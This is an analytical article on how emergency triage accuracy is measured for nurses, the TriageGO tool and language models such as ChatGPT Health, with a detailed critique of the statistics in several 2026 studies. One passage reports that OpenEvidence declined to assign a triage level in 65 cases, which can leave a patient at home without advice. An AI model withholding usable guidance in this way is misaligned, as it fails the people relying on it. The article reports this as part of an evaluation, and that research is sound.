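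Later events are the most objective standard, but they can be a poor guide to what a patient needed on arrival. Early treatment may prevent an intensive care admission, so a correct urgent rating can be scored as over-triage. A patient may also deteriorate days later for reasons no nurse could have foreseen. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* is an extreme example. Its 145 patients had chest pain or breathlessness, and the study counted only those admitted to a coronary or intensive care unit as needing urgent care. By that standard, the ESI under-triaged 1.3% and over-triaged 65.5%. But chest pain is urgent until someone has ruled out a heart attack, so much of this over-triage was sensible caution.

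| Study of nurses using the ESI | Reference standard | Under-triage, share of all cases | Over-triage, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinson and colleagues | Level reassigned by the physician | about 8.8% | about 8.3% |
| Sax and colleagues (2023) | Resources and interventions during the visit | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| *SINEH* study | Coronary or intensive care admission | 1.3% | 65.5% |

The ratio of over-triage to under-triage is about 1 in the first row, 9 in the second and 50 in the third. The patients, hospitals and nurses also differ, so the reference standards cannot explain all of the variation. Isolating the effect of the standard requires scoring the same decisions against more than one.

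### One set of decisions, two standards: the Hong Kong study

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested two versions of the language model DeepSeek-V3 on 236 visits to a large public hospital in Hong Kong. The city's triage scale has five categories, with target waiting times of 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes. The baseline version received the nurse's triage note and the definitions of the categories. The retrieval version could also look up relevant sections of the Hong Kong guidelines and similar cases from a database of 3,000 other visits to the same hospital. It drew a provisional category from each source, then reconciled them into one answer.

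For the expert standard, two senior nurses categorised each case from the triage information alone, and a third settled disagreements. For the outcome standard, Wong and Wong sorted patients into three tiers. The 13 patients in the top tier had signs of life-threatening illness, such as very abnormal vital signs, emergency surgery or death. The 117 in the middle tier needed a hospital bed or substantial treatment such as intravenous medicine. The 96 in the lowest tier needed neither. Ten patients left before a doctor saw them, so they had no outcome to score.

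The most important boundary in this hospital is between categories 3 and 4, because patients above it typically wait about half an hour and patients below it about four hours. The next table therefore treats categories 1 to 3 as higher care. The outcome columns count patients in the top two tiers as having needed higher care. Under-triage is the percentage of patients who needed higher care but were assigned lower care, and over-triage is the percentage of patients who did not need higher care but were assigned it. The expert columns are calculated from the published precision and recall for each group.

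| | Under-triage, experts | Over-triage, experts | Under-triage, outcomes | Over-triage, outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrieval model** | 0 of 128 (0%) | 17 of 108 (15.7%) | 6 of 130 (4.6%) | 19 of 96 (19.8%) |
| **Baseline model** | 4 of 128 (3.1%) | 30 of 108 (27.8%) | 8 of 130 (6.2%) | 30 of 96 (31.3%) |
| **Nurses on duty** | not reported | not reported | 13 of 130 (10.0%) | 18 of 96 (18.8%) |

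The retrieval model made no under-triage errors by the experts' judgement and six by the patients' outcomes. The experts must also have put those six patients in category 4 or 5, since they agreed with every category 4 or 5 answer the model gave. The danger may not have been visible at triage, or the outcome standard may be too broad. Its middle tier includes everyone who needed a hospital bed, and some of those patients can safely wait two hours for a doctor.

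The choice of standard has an even larger effect on over-triage. The retrieval model put 56 patients in categories 1 and 2, and the experts thought 13 of them belonged in a less urgent category. If only the top outcome tier justifies such urgency, 43 of the 56 were over-triaged, but none were if the middle tier justifies it too.

Which tiers count as needing higher care also affects how accurate the nurses appear. They missed 13 patients when the top two tiers counted, but none when only the top tier did. Both versions of the model also found all 13 patients in the top tier. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because very abnormal vital signs are part of the definition of the top tier and also appear in the triage note, which made some of these patients easy to find. With only 13 patients, zero misses is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 21%.

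Wong and Wong combined the errors into a weighted harm score. Placing a top-tier patient in category 4 or 5 added 5 points, placing a middle-tier patient there added 2, and placing a lowest-tier patient in categories 1 to 3 added 1. The nurses scored 13 × 2 + 18 = 44 points, the baseline model 8 × 2 + 30 = 46 and the retrieval model 6 × 2 + 19 = 31. Only the retrieval model's advantage over the baseline model was statistically significant, not its advantage over the nurses.

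The ranking of the nurses and the baseline model depends on the weights. If missing a middle-tier patient added 3 penalty points instead of 2, the nurses would have 57 and the baseline model 54. The order reverses at a weight of 2.4, and the study includes no clinical evidence for preferring 2 to 3. The retrieval model ranks first at either weight. However, the study covered only one hospital, the models worked from notes that nurses had already written, and nobody acted on the models' answers.

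### Weighted kappa and the direction of errors

Wong and Wong's main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, a common score for triage systems with several levels. Kappa measures how much two sets of ratings agree beyond chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The weighted version penalizes larger disagreements more.

Suppose a system sorts 100 patients into three levels, and overestimates the urgency of 10 patients in the middle level.

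| Correct level | Assigned: now | Assigned: within an hour | Assigned: can wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Within an hour | 10 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| Can wait | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |

The calculation begins with a quadratic weight for each cell, which is the square of the distance between the two levels divided by the square of the largest possible distance. With three levels, a correct answer has weight 0, a one-level error 1/4 and a two-level error 1. The observed disagreement is the sum of each count times its weight, which here is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5.

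Next comes the disagreement expected by chance. The expected count in each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of patients. For patients who should be seen within an hour but are assigned "now", that is 60 × 30 / 100 = 18. Across the whole table, chance would produce 50 one-level errors and 10 two-level errors, so the expected disagreement is 50 × 1/4 + 10 × 1 = 22.5. Weighted kappa is then:

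κ = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement = 1 − 2.5/22.5 = 0.89

Now suppose a second system tells those 10 patients that they can wait. It has 10 under-triaged patients and no over-triaged ones, the reverse of the first system. The observed disagreement is still 2.5 and the expected disagreement is still 22.5, so kappa is still 0.89. Squaring the distance removes its sign, so a one-level error gets the same weight in either direction.

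Quadratic weights also penalize small errors lightly. On a five-level scale, a one-level error has a weight of 1/16, so 16 of them add as much observed disagreement as one four-level error. The penalty is the same whichever levels are involved. In Hong Kong, moving a patient from category 1 to 2 adds 10 minutes to the target wait, while moving a patient from 3 to 4 adds 90. The light penalty for small errors helps explain how the baseline model could have a weighted kappa of 0.80 while giving the wrong category in 46% of cases. The retrieval model scored 0.90 and was wrong in 20%.

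Wong and Wong conclude that the retrieval model's agreement was comparable to that of experts, citing the kappa of 0.887 between the two senior nurses. This comparison favours the model because its score measures agreement with a consensus in which a third nurse had resolved the disputes, while the nurses' score measures agreement between two individuals. A fairer comparison would score a separate nurse against the same consensus.

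Van der Wulp and van Stel proposed a different remedy in 2009: choosing kappa's weights according to the severity of the mistriage. Their paper's title gives the main result: *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability of emergency department triage systems*. Severity weights can treat under-triage as worse than over-triage. Halving every over-triage weight in the three-level example raises the cautious system's kappa to 0.92 and lowers the other system's to 0.86. Such weights need a reference standard, because when two nurses disagree, nobody can otherwise say which of them under-triaged the patient. They also make the score depend on someone's view of how much worse under-triage is. Quadratic weights depend on a view too, that the two errors are equally bad, but a reader may not notice it.

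### TriageGO: what changed when nurses used a model

TriageGO, a commercial tool, offers some evidence of what happens when nurses receive a model's advice during real visits. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the probabilities of needing critical care, needing emergency surgery and being admitted to hospital. The first two probabilities determine whether it recommends level 1 or 2, and the third guides its choice among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommended level with a short explanation and can overrule it.

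Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) evaluated the tool at three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system, which introduced it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. They compared the 180 days before and after its introduction at each site. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) used the same data for an economic evaluation, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, which also summarises the main changes.

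| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
| Visits in the economic analysis | 81,464 | 89,259 |

The tool mainly moved patients out of the crowded middle level and into the levels that departments can treat in a fast-track area. After adjusting for other factors, Taylor and colleagues attributed about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. The shift in levels could mean that the tool corrected over-triage, if the Yale nurses had been over-triaging as often as those in California, but it could also mean that the tool led nurses to under-triage more patients. Distinguishing between these explanations requires error rates against a reference standard, which the economic evaluation doesn't include.

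The results could also have other explanations. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the tool. Consecutive half-years fall in different seasons, and the earliest comparison began during the COVID-19 pandemic, when fewer people were visiting emergency departments. Adjustment can reduce these problems but can't eliminate them, especially for the 9.6% rise in visits.

That rise accounts for most of the financial gain. Revenue rose by $15.4 million, from $138.3 million to $153.7 million. Levin and colleagues did not measure costs but estimated them in two ways. If most of a department's costs are fixed, so that extra patients add little cost, costs rose by $2.9 million and the hospitals' margin by $12.6 million. If each visit costs the same however busy the department is, costs rose by $14.5 million and the margin by only $0.9 million. A full department that becomes 5% more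 efficient could pay up to $66.02 per visit for such a tool without losing money under the first assumption, but only $4.69 under the second. Neither calculation includes the harm to patients whom the tool helped to under-triage or the benefit to those it helped to identify as urgent.

The people who evaluated the tool have a financial interest in it. Johns Hopkins University developed the technology and licensed it to Radiometer, a subsidiary of the Danaher Corporation, which funded the economic evaluation. According to the disclosures by Levin and colleagues, Levin and Hinson work for another Danaher subsidiary and are entitled to royalties. Two more of the eight authors had worked for Danaher subsidiaries, and two others, including Taylor, had research funding from one. Taylor and Hinson also co-wrote the 2025 study that supplied the data. These ties strengthen the case for an independent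 trial that reports both error rates, though they don't make the figures wrong.

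## ChatGPT Health: what a 52% under-triage rate measured

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, on 7 January 2026. One stated purpose was to advise users how urgently to follow up with a clinician, and no nurse or physician checks that advice before users act on it. Two days after the launch, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing the tool. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, and news outlets repeated the figure widely. The figure accurately describes 64 responses about two medical conditions, but it is a poor estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general.

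### The Mount Sinai stress test

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version contained only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They produced 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing four details: the patient's race (Black or white) and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to care such as limited insurance. This gave 960 prompts, each entered in a new conversation.

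Every prompt required a short explanation, a confidence percentage and one letter from A to D. The letters stood for the same four levels that Linzmayer and colleagues use, from monitoring at home (A) to going to the emergency department now (D). The prompt also included instructions to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if the model would normally ask a question first.

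Three physicians, all authors of the paper, labelled the vignettes using clinical guidelines that one of them had compiled. Their agreement was very high (kappa 0.90). They accepted only one triage level for 30 vignettes. The other 30 were boundary cases with two acceptable levels. In 24 of these, the two levels were the emergency department and an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. The next table covers the 30 vignettes with one acceptable level.

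| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| Weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

The two best-known results are rates that each cover patients with one level of need. ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies and too much in 83 of 128 responses to patients who could stay at home. Across all 480 responses in the table, the under-triage rate was 9.0% and the over-triage rate was 24.8%. On the boundary cases, only 3 of 480 responses fell below the lowest acceptable level.

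The over-triage was milder than the 64.8% rate might suggest. Most of the over-triaged answers were one level too high, typically advising an appointment in the coming weeks, and none sent the patient to an emergency department. The breakdown by medical field in the supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues shows that the 83 answers came from four scenarios: rectal bleeding in a young adult (31 of 32 responses), palpitations (20), blood in the urine after exercise (19) and a sore throat (13). Some doctors might consider an appointment for rectal bleeding sensible.

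Missing information explains much of the rest. The over-triage rate for patients who could stay at home was 95.3% when the message contained only symptoms and history, and 34.4% when it included findings. All 13 over-triaged answers about the sore throat came from the version without a test for strep, a bacterial infection that may need antibiotics. When the message included a negative test, the model recommended home care every time.

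Some reports misstated these results. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) said that 64.8% of "safe individuals" were wrongly advised to seek immediate care. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* gave failure rates of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies, but those are the shares the model got right. That mistake is easy to make because the paper's abstract puts the two percentages in brackets directly after a reference to "dangerous failures".

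A single letter also leaves out parts of a response, such as the banner linking to a suicide crisis line that ChatGPT Health sometimes displayed. In one vignette, a 27-year-old man had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. The model chose "24 to 48 hours" in all 32 responses, so its triage score stayed the same. But the banner appeared in all 16 responses to the version without test results and in none of the 16 to the version with normal results. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes, and less reliably when patients had identified a method than when they had not.

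### The effect of reassuring remarks

Half of the variants included a remark that played down the symptoms, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", or one that raised a false alarm. On boundary cases, the model's answer differed from its baseline answer in 8 of 240 responses without a remark (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6.

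Answers changed four times as often with a remark (32 of 240) as without one (8 of 240), so the published odds ratio does not mean "twelve times as likely". The odds ratio calculated directly from the counts is (32/208)/(8/232), or about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that gives each vignette its own baseline, and so estimates the effect within a vignette. Of the 32 answers that changed with a remark, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted, so the remarks did not usually lead to unsafe advice. Of all 40 changes, with or without a remark, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care.

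The odds ratio applies only to boundary cases. In vignettes with one correct answer, either care within 24 to 48 hours or the emergency department, 15 of 112 responses under-triaged the case when a remark was included, compared with 20 of 112 when it wasn't. Chance could explain the difference. The study therefore doesn't show that a friend's reassurance caused ChatGPT Health to miss emergencies. Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) nevertheless described the tool as "easily persuaded by friends and family members".

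The other details had no statistically significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out an important effect. Under-triage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, and the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

### Thirty-three of 64 responses

The 64 responses to emergencies came from four vignettes covering two conditions. One was an asthma attack in a 36-year-old man who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used his rescue inhaler four times with partial relief. In the version with findings, his oxygen level was slightly low, his peak flow (how fast he could breathe out) was about 60% of his best, and the carbon dioxide in his blood was slightly raised. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which clears carbon dioxide, so a raised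 level can mean they are tiring.

The other condition was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes acids build up in the blood. The patient was a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who was thirsty, urinating often and mildly nauseated. When the vignette included blood tests, they confirmed early ketoacidosis.

| Vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
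| Asthma, with findings | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |

All 33 answers recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and 28 of them concerned asthma. Several of the asthma explanations mentioned the warning signs but gave more weight to the man's ability to speak in full sentences. The errors on ketoacidosis occurred only when the model had the blood test results. Those answers often identified the condition but described the normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring.

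The 95% confidence interval around 51.6% would run from about 40% to 63% if the 64 responses had come from 64 unrelated patients, but each vignette supplied 16 responses about nearly the same patient. Changing the patient's race or adding a transport problem does not test whether the model recognises other emergencies. If a model gave the same answer to all 16 variants, the last 15 would add nothing to an estimate of how many kinds of emergency it misses.

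Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses per vignette, and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same vignette, from 0 (no more alike than responses to different vignettes) to 1 (identical). The four counts in the table give a ρ of about 0.62. The design effect is then 1 + 15 × 0.62, or about 10.3, so the 64 responses carry roughly as much information as six independent ones. An interval based on six responses runs from about 20% to 82%. This interval is probably still too narrow, because four vignettes are too few to estimate ρ well and the two vignettes in each pair describe the same illness. Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for repeated variants in their statistical tests, but their paper gives no interval for the 51.6%.

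The under-triage rate also depends on how the physicians labelled the vignettes. For 24 boundary vignettes, including suspected appendicitis and upper gut bleeding, they accepted either the emergency department or care in 24 to 48 hours. The model chose the later option 72.7% of the time, and all of those answers counted as correct. If the physicians had accepted only the emergency department, the under-triage rate would have been about 70% of 448 responses. If they had instead treated the asthma attack as a boundary case, only the ketoacidosis vignettes would have counted toward the rate, which would have been 16% (5 errors in 32 responses).

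### Peer review and OpenAI's response

Reviewers noticed several of these problems, according to the peer review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper. One asked how many emergency vignettes there were and questioned whether four could support the paper's main claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small but said the failures were "not ambiguous". On 27 January they also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses.

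Combining the two sets gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. The reviewer similarly wrote that the model's performance on emergencies then seemed better than the paper had first presented it. The combined rate is no more representative than the original, because it depends just as heavily on which conditions the researchers chose. OpenAI may also have updated the model between the two tests. The added cases do support the narrower conclusion that the tool recognised emergencies with classic symptoms but had trouble when the danger depended on how an illness might develop. Girish Nadkarni, the paper's senior author, described this difficulty to OPB in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) as an "element of time".

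The same reviewer objected to counting 960 tests when most variations barely changed the answers. The objection is valid for the emergency rate, but the repetition is useful for measuring the effect of a remark or the patient's race, because each vignette is compared with other versions of itself.

Reviewers also doubted that the prompts resembled what patients write, and one suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept requiring the model to answer with a letter because this made scoring reproducible, and they listed the requirement as a limitation. They had not tried any other wording. They argued that real users would describe their symptoms less clearly, so the true error rate was unlikely to be lower. Another objection was that people with emergencies tend to call an ambulance. They replied that the tool is available day and night and accepts urgent questions,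 and that OpenAI's own health benchmark includes emergency referrals.

The model's confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and within the same vignette it did not predict which answers were correct. A user therefore could not have relied on the confidence score to spot bad advice.

OpenAI welcomed the research but argued, according to Digital Health Insights, that the tool is meant for conversations in which users add information in reply to follow-up questions. The researchers again replied that vaguer descriptions from real patients would be unlikely to improve its performance. That reply addresses the quality of the first message but not what a follow-up question might reveal, and neither side had tested the tool in a conversation.

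### The Macquarie replication

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney examined how much the result depended on the form of the test in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Their two studies used other leading models because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia.

The first study tested five models on 17 new scenarios, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. With the Mount Sinai answer instructions, the models chose the correct triage level 63.6% of the time. When they received patient-style messages without those instructions and answered in their own words, accuracy was 70.1%. Two of the five models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges and converted the free-text answers into answer letters.

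The effect was much larger for one asthma scenario, in which the researchers changed only the form of the answer. When asked to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in all 25 attempts when asked to answer in free text. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

An early version of the paper, which reported only this study, concluded that the problem was the evaluation format rather than the models' capability. The second study, which complicated that conclusion, used the basic variant of the 60 original vignettes, with a white male patient, no remark and no obstacle to care. Six models answered in four formats, two of which used patient-style rewrites that preserved every medical fact and were checked by a second physician.

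| Message | Form of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Natural language and free text had improved accuracy in the first study, but here they reduced it slightly. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural interaction improves performance and suggested several reasons for the reversal. The first study used different and often sparser cases, and it changed the system prompt and the answer format together. Converting a prose answer into a letter can also introduce errors, and this step is unnecessary when the model gives the letter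 directly.

Within each format, results differed widely between the four emergency vignettes. The next table shows how often each vignette led to an emergency department referral. A range means that the two models used to judge the free-text answers gave different results.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, rewrite, free text | Six models, rewrite, letter |
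|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1/16 | 4/12 | 0/12 | 2/12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 3/16 | 12/12 | 7–8/12 | 12/12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16/16 | 12/12 | 3–6/12 | 12/12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 11/16 | 12/12 | 12/12 | 12/12 |

The 50% rate in free text is close to the original 52%, but the errors were different. Many of the six models' errors were on ketoacidosis cases without blood tests, which ChatGPT Health had triaged correctly every time.

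The 17% rate for the original prompt also has a weakness, because it leaves out every variant with a remark from a friend. In a smaller test, the Macquarie researchers ran all 16 variants of each of the two symptoms-only vignettes. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in all 32 responses, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16. On ketoacidosis, Claude Opus was correct in all 8 variants without a remark but in only 1 of the 8 with one. Testing only the basic variant would have missed this failure, which suggests that false reassurance may change some models' advice even in a clear emergency. The Mount Sinai study did not find this effect for ChatGPT Health.

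A follow-up study of three smaller open models, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, found that whether free-text answers help or hurt accuracy depends on the model. On the patient-style rewrites, Gemma 3 4B was 17 percentage points more accurate when it answered in free text than when it had to choose a letter. Gemma 3 12B was 10 points less accurate in free text and Qwen3-8B was 7 points less accurate, though the Qwen3-8B difference could be chance. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Using activity recorded while the models processed the description of the patient, the classifiers distinguished emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats. In the two models that did better with letters, this signal was much weaker at the point where they chose the letter. Tests of a dozen other models, covered in the next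 section, also show that the answer format can matter.

### Advice that depends on what the patient finds

Much of the 50% under-triage in free text came from answers that did not recommend a single triage level. For ketoacidosis without blood tests, the models typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones at once, to see a doctor that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used keyword searches and found this kind of advice in 60% of all free-text answers, and in 34 of 48 answers to the four emergency vignettes. The models asked the patient at least one question in 37% of all answers.

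Conditional advice assigns different levels of care to different findings. The patient in this vignette has ketoacidosis, so under this advice accurate readings would send him to the emergency department, and so would having no meter. The four-level scale allows only one level per response. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so they recorded "see a doctor today" as "24 to 48 hours". The scale has no level for same-day care, so an appointment this afternoon gets the same score as one the day after tomorrow. In the emergency vignettes, every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was one level too low.

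A physician reviewed 24 deliberately difficult answers without seeing the judges' scores, rated 23 of them, and judged 20 of those safe. On 15 disputed answers, the physician's own choice of triage level fell within the Mount Sinai range only six times. The physician also disagreed that the emergency department was the only defensible destination for the man with asthma. This is one doctor's opinion of a small, unrepresentative sample, but it suggests that the three Mount Sinai physicians may have agreed so often partly because they interpreted the same guidelines in the same way.

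Conditional advice should not automatically count as correct either. It works only if the patient takes the reading, understands it and acts on it, and trials with real users show that people often misapply a chatbot's advice. "Go now if you get worse" also does little for someone who already needs to be in hospital. An evaluator could score the plan by checking where each instruction would lead given the patient's true condition, and separately record whether the patient could reasonably carry it out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose what they call the most important missing experiment in the field, a test in which the model can ask its question and receive a scripted answer before its final recommendation is scored.

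It is unclear how much of the format effect comes from scoring, because the models produced a new response in each format. Having to choose a letter may have changed the advice as well as how it was recorded. On the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, the models chose the emergency department in all 12 forced-letter responses. The free-text plans may have amounted to the same advice, or having to choose may have made the models more cautious.

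### Other systems on the same prompts

When systems answer identical prompts in the same format, differences between their results are harder to attribute to the test. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ran the 960 Mount Sinai prompts through OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that searches the medical literature before it answers. Two of the researchers also worked on the original study.

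| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage of emergencies | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Under-triage of emergencies, symptoms only | 46.9% | 25% |
| Under-triage of emergencies, with findings | 56.2% | 0% |
| Over-triage of patients who could stay home | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Responses without a triage level, all 960 prompts | 0 | 65 |

OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health with only slightly more over-triage, so greater overall caution is unlikely to explain the difference. A friend's remark had no detectable effect on its answers. But its 12.5% under-triage rate (8 errors in 64 responses) comes from the same four vignettes, so it is no better than ChatGPT Health's 52% as an estimate of how often the system misses emergencies in general.

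The 65 refusals also affect the comparison. OpenEvidence declined to choose a level only when a vignette gave just symptoms and concerned home care or a routine appointment. In those cases it asked for more evidence. Jia and colleagues excluded these responses when calculating its accuracy on single-answer vignettes, so its score of 71.3% represents about 320 correct answers out of the 449 responses that gave a level. Dividing by all 480 prompts, as they did for ChatGPT Health, gives 66.7%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's 66.2%. Whether a refusal is a failure depends on the user, because a physician can look up the missing result, but a patient at home may be left without advice.

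The asthma vignette with findings is the best evidence of a real weakness in ChatGPT Health, which recommended the emergency department in only 3 of 16 responses. OpenEvidence did so in all 16, and the six Macquarie models did so in all 12 runs of the basic variant, in the same forced-letter format. The answer format alone therefore cannot explain ChatGPT Health's errors on this vignette. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, and the model's smaller size may partly explain them. The symptoms-only version is weaker evidence, because most of the Macquarie models' answers also recommended less urgent care than the emergency department and a physician disputed the label.

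These comparisons show that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health handled at least one dangerous presentation worse than other systems did. They don't show that it missed half of all emergencies, nor do the Macquarie results show that it was safe. The January figures may not apply to Health in ChatGPT, the new space for health questions and medical records that OpenAI introduced in July 2026 (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). A later study of respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that the general-purpose ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses (8%). That study used different cases and a different product, so it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the asthma error. Running the original asthma prompts through the current health tool would test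 that more directly.

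## Language-model benchmarks: equal accuracy, different errors

Four emergency vignettes are too few to estimate how often a model misses emergencies. A benchmark, a fixed set of cases for comparing models, can contain hundreds. Benchmarks also show that models with almost the same accuracy can make very different mistakes.

### AcuityBench and its two formats

Linzmayer and colleagues built AcuityBench from 914 cases in five public collections. They took 369 conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, 362 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, 78 of the Mount Sinai vignettes, 60 synthetic messages to a clinic and 45 vignettes written to test symptom checkers. They kept the original labels for 247 cases. Twenty emergency physicians labelled the other 667, five to a case.

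The physicians disagreed too much on 217 cases to support a single answer. Another 170 were boundary cases, which left 527 "clear" cases with one correct level. Physicians still disagreed on some of these, because a case counted as clear even if three physicians chose one level and two chose the next.

Twelve models answered every case five times in each of two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model read definitions of the four urgency levels and picked a letter. In the conversational format, it replied as it would to any user, and a second model, GPT-4.1, judged which level the reply's main recommendation matched. The model's final answer for each case and format was the most frequent of the five, with ties going to the more urgent level.

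GPT-5.4 was correct on 77.2% of clear cases in both formats, but its errors changed direction. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| GPT-5.4, 527 clear cases | Multiple choice | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 407 (77.2%) | 407 (77.2%) |
| Over-triage | 75 (14.2%) | 26 (4.9%) |
| Under-triage | 45 (8.5%) | 94 (17.8%) |

When the format changed, the number of people who got advice that was not urgent enough more than doubled, a difference that comparing only accuracy scores would miss.

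The other 11 models also over-triaged less and under-triaged more in conversation. When a model's two answers differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time on average. In emergencies, replies often opened with less urgent advice, such as contacting a doctor, and listed the reasons to go to hospital further down. Opening with less urgent advice is appropriate for people who can safely wait, so the models were more accurate in conversation at the two least urgent levels and less accurate at the two most urgent.

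Scoring may explain part of the shift, because the judge could have counted conditional advice as less urgent than an emergency referral, as the Macquarie study did. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 132 replies. One agreed with the judge on 75% of them and the other on 84%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The judge's labels were not consistently less urgent than theirs. This supports the judge's labels, but it doesn't show what a worried patient would do after reading a reply. The prompts also differed, since only the multiple-choice one explained which cases need an emergency department's resources.

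### How many cases can go wrong in each direction

Of the 527 clear cases, 77 belonged at home, 110 needed a doctor within weeks, 78 needed one within 24 to 48 hours and 262 were emergencies. Over-triage was therefore possible in only 265 cases (all but the emergencies) and under-triage in 450 (all but those that belonged at home). The published rates divide the number of each error by all 527 cases, which understates how often over-triage occurred where it was possible.

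Each error rate should be calculated only over the cases where that error was possible, which is the four-level equivalent of rates by need. Calculated this way, GPT-5.4's over-triage rate in multiple choice rises from 14.2% to 28% (75 of 265), and its under-triage rate rises from 8.5% to 10% (45 of 450). In conversation, its over-triage rate is 10% and its under-triage rate is 21%.

The correction can change whether a model seems to lean toward over-triage or under-triage. The next table shows five models whose multiple-choice accuracies were within about three percentage points of each other.

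| Model | Correct | Over-triage, all cases | Under-triage, all cases | Over-triage, where possible | Under-triage, where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 36% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 11% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 28% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 8.4% | 14.8% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.1% | 18.2% | 5.7% | 36% | 7% |

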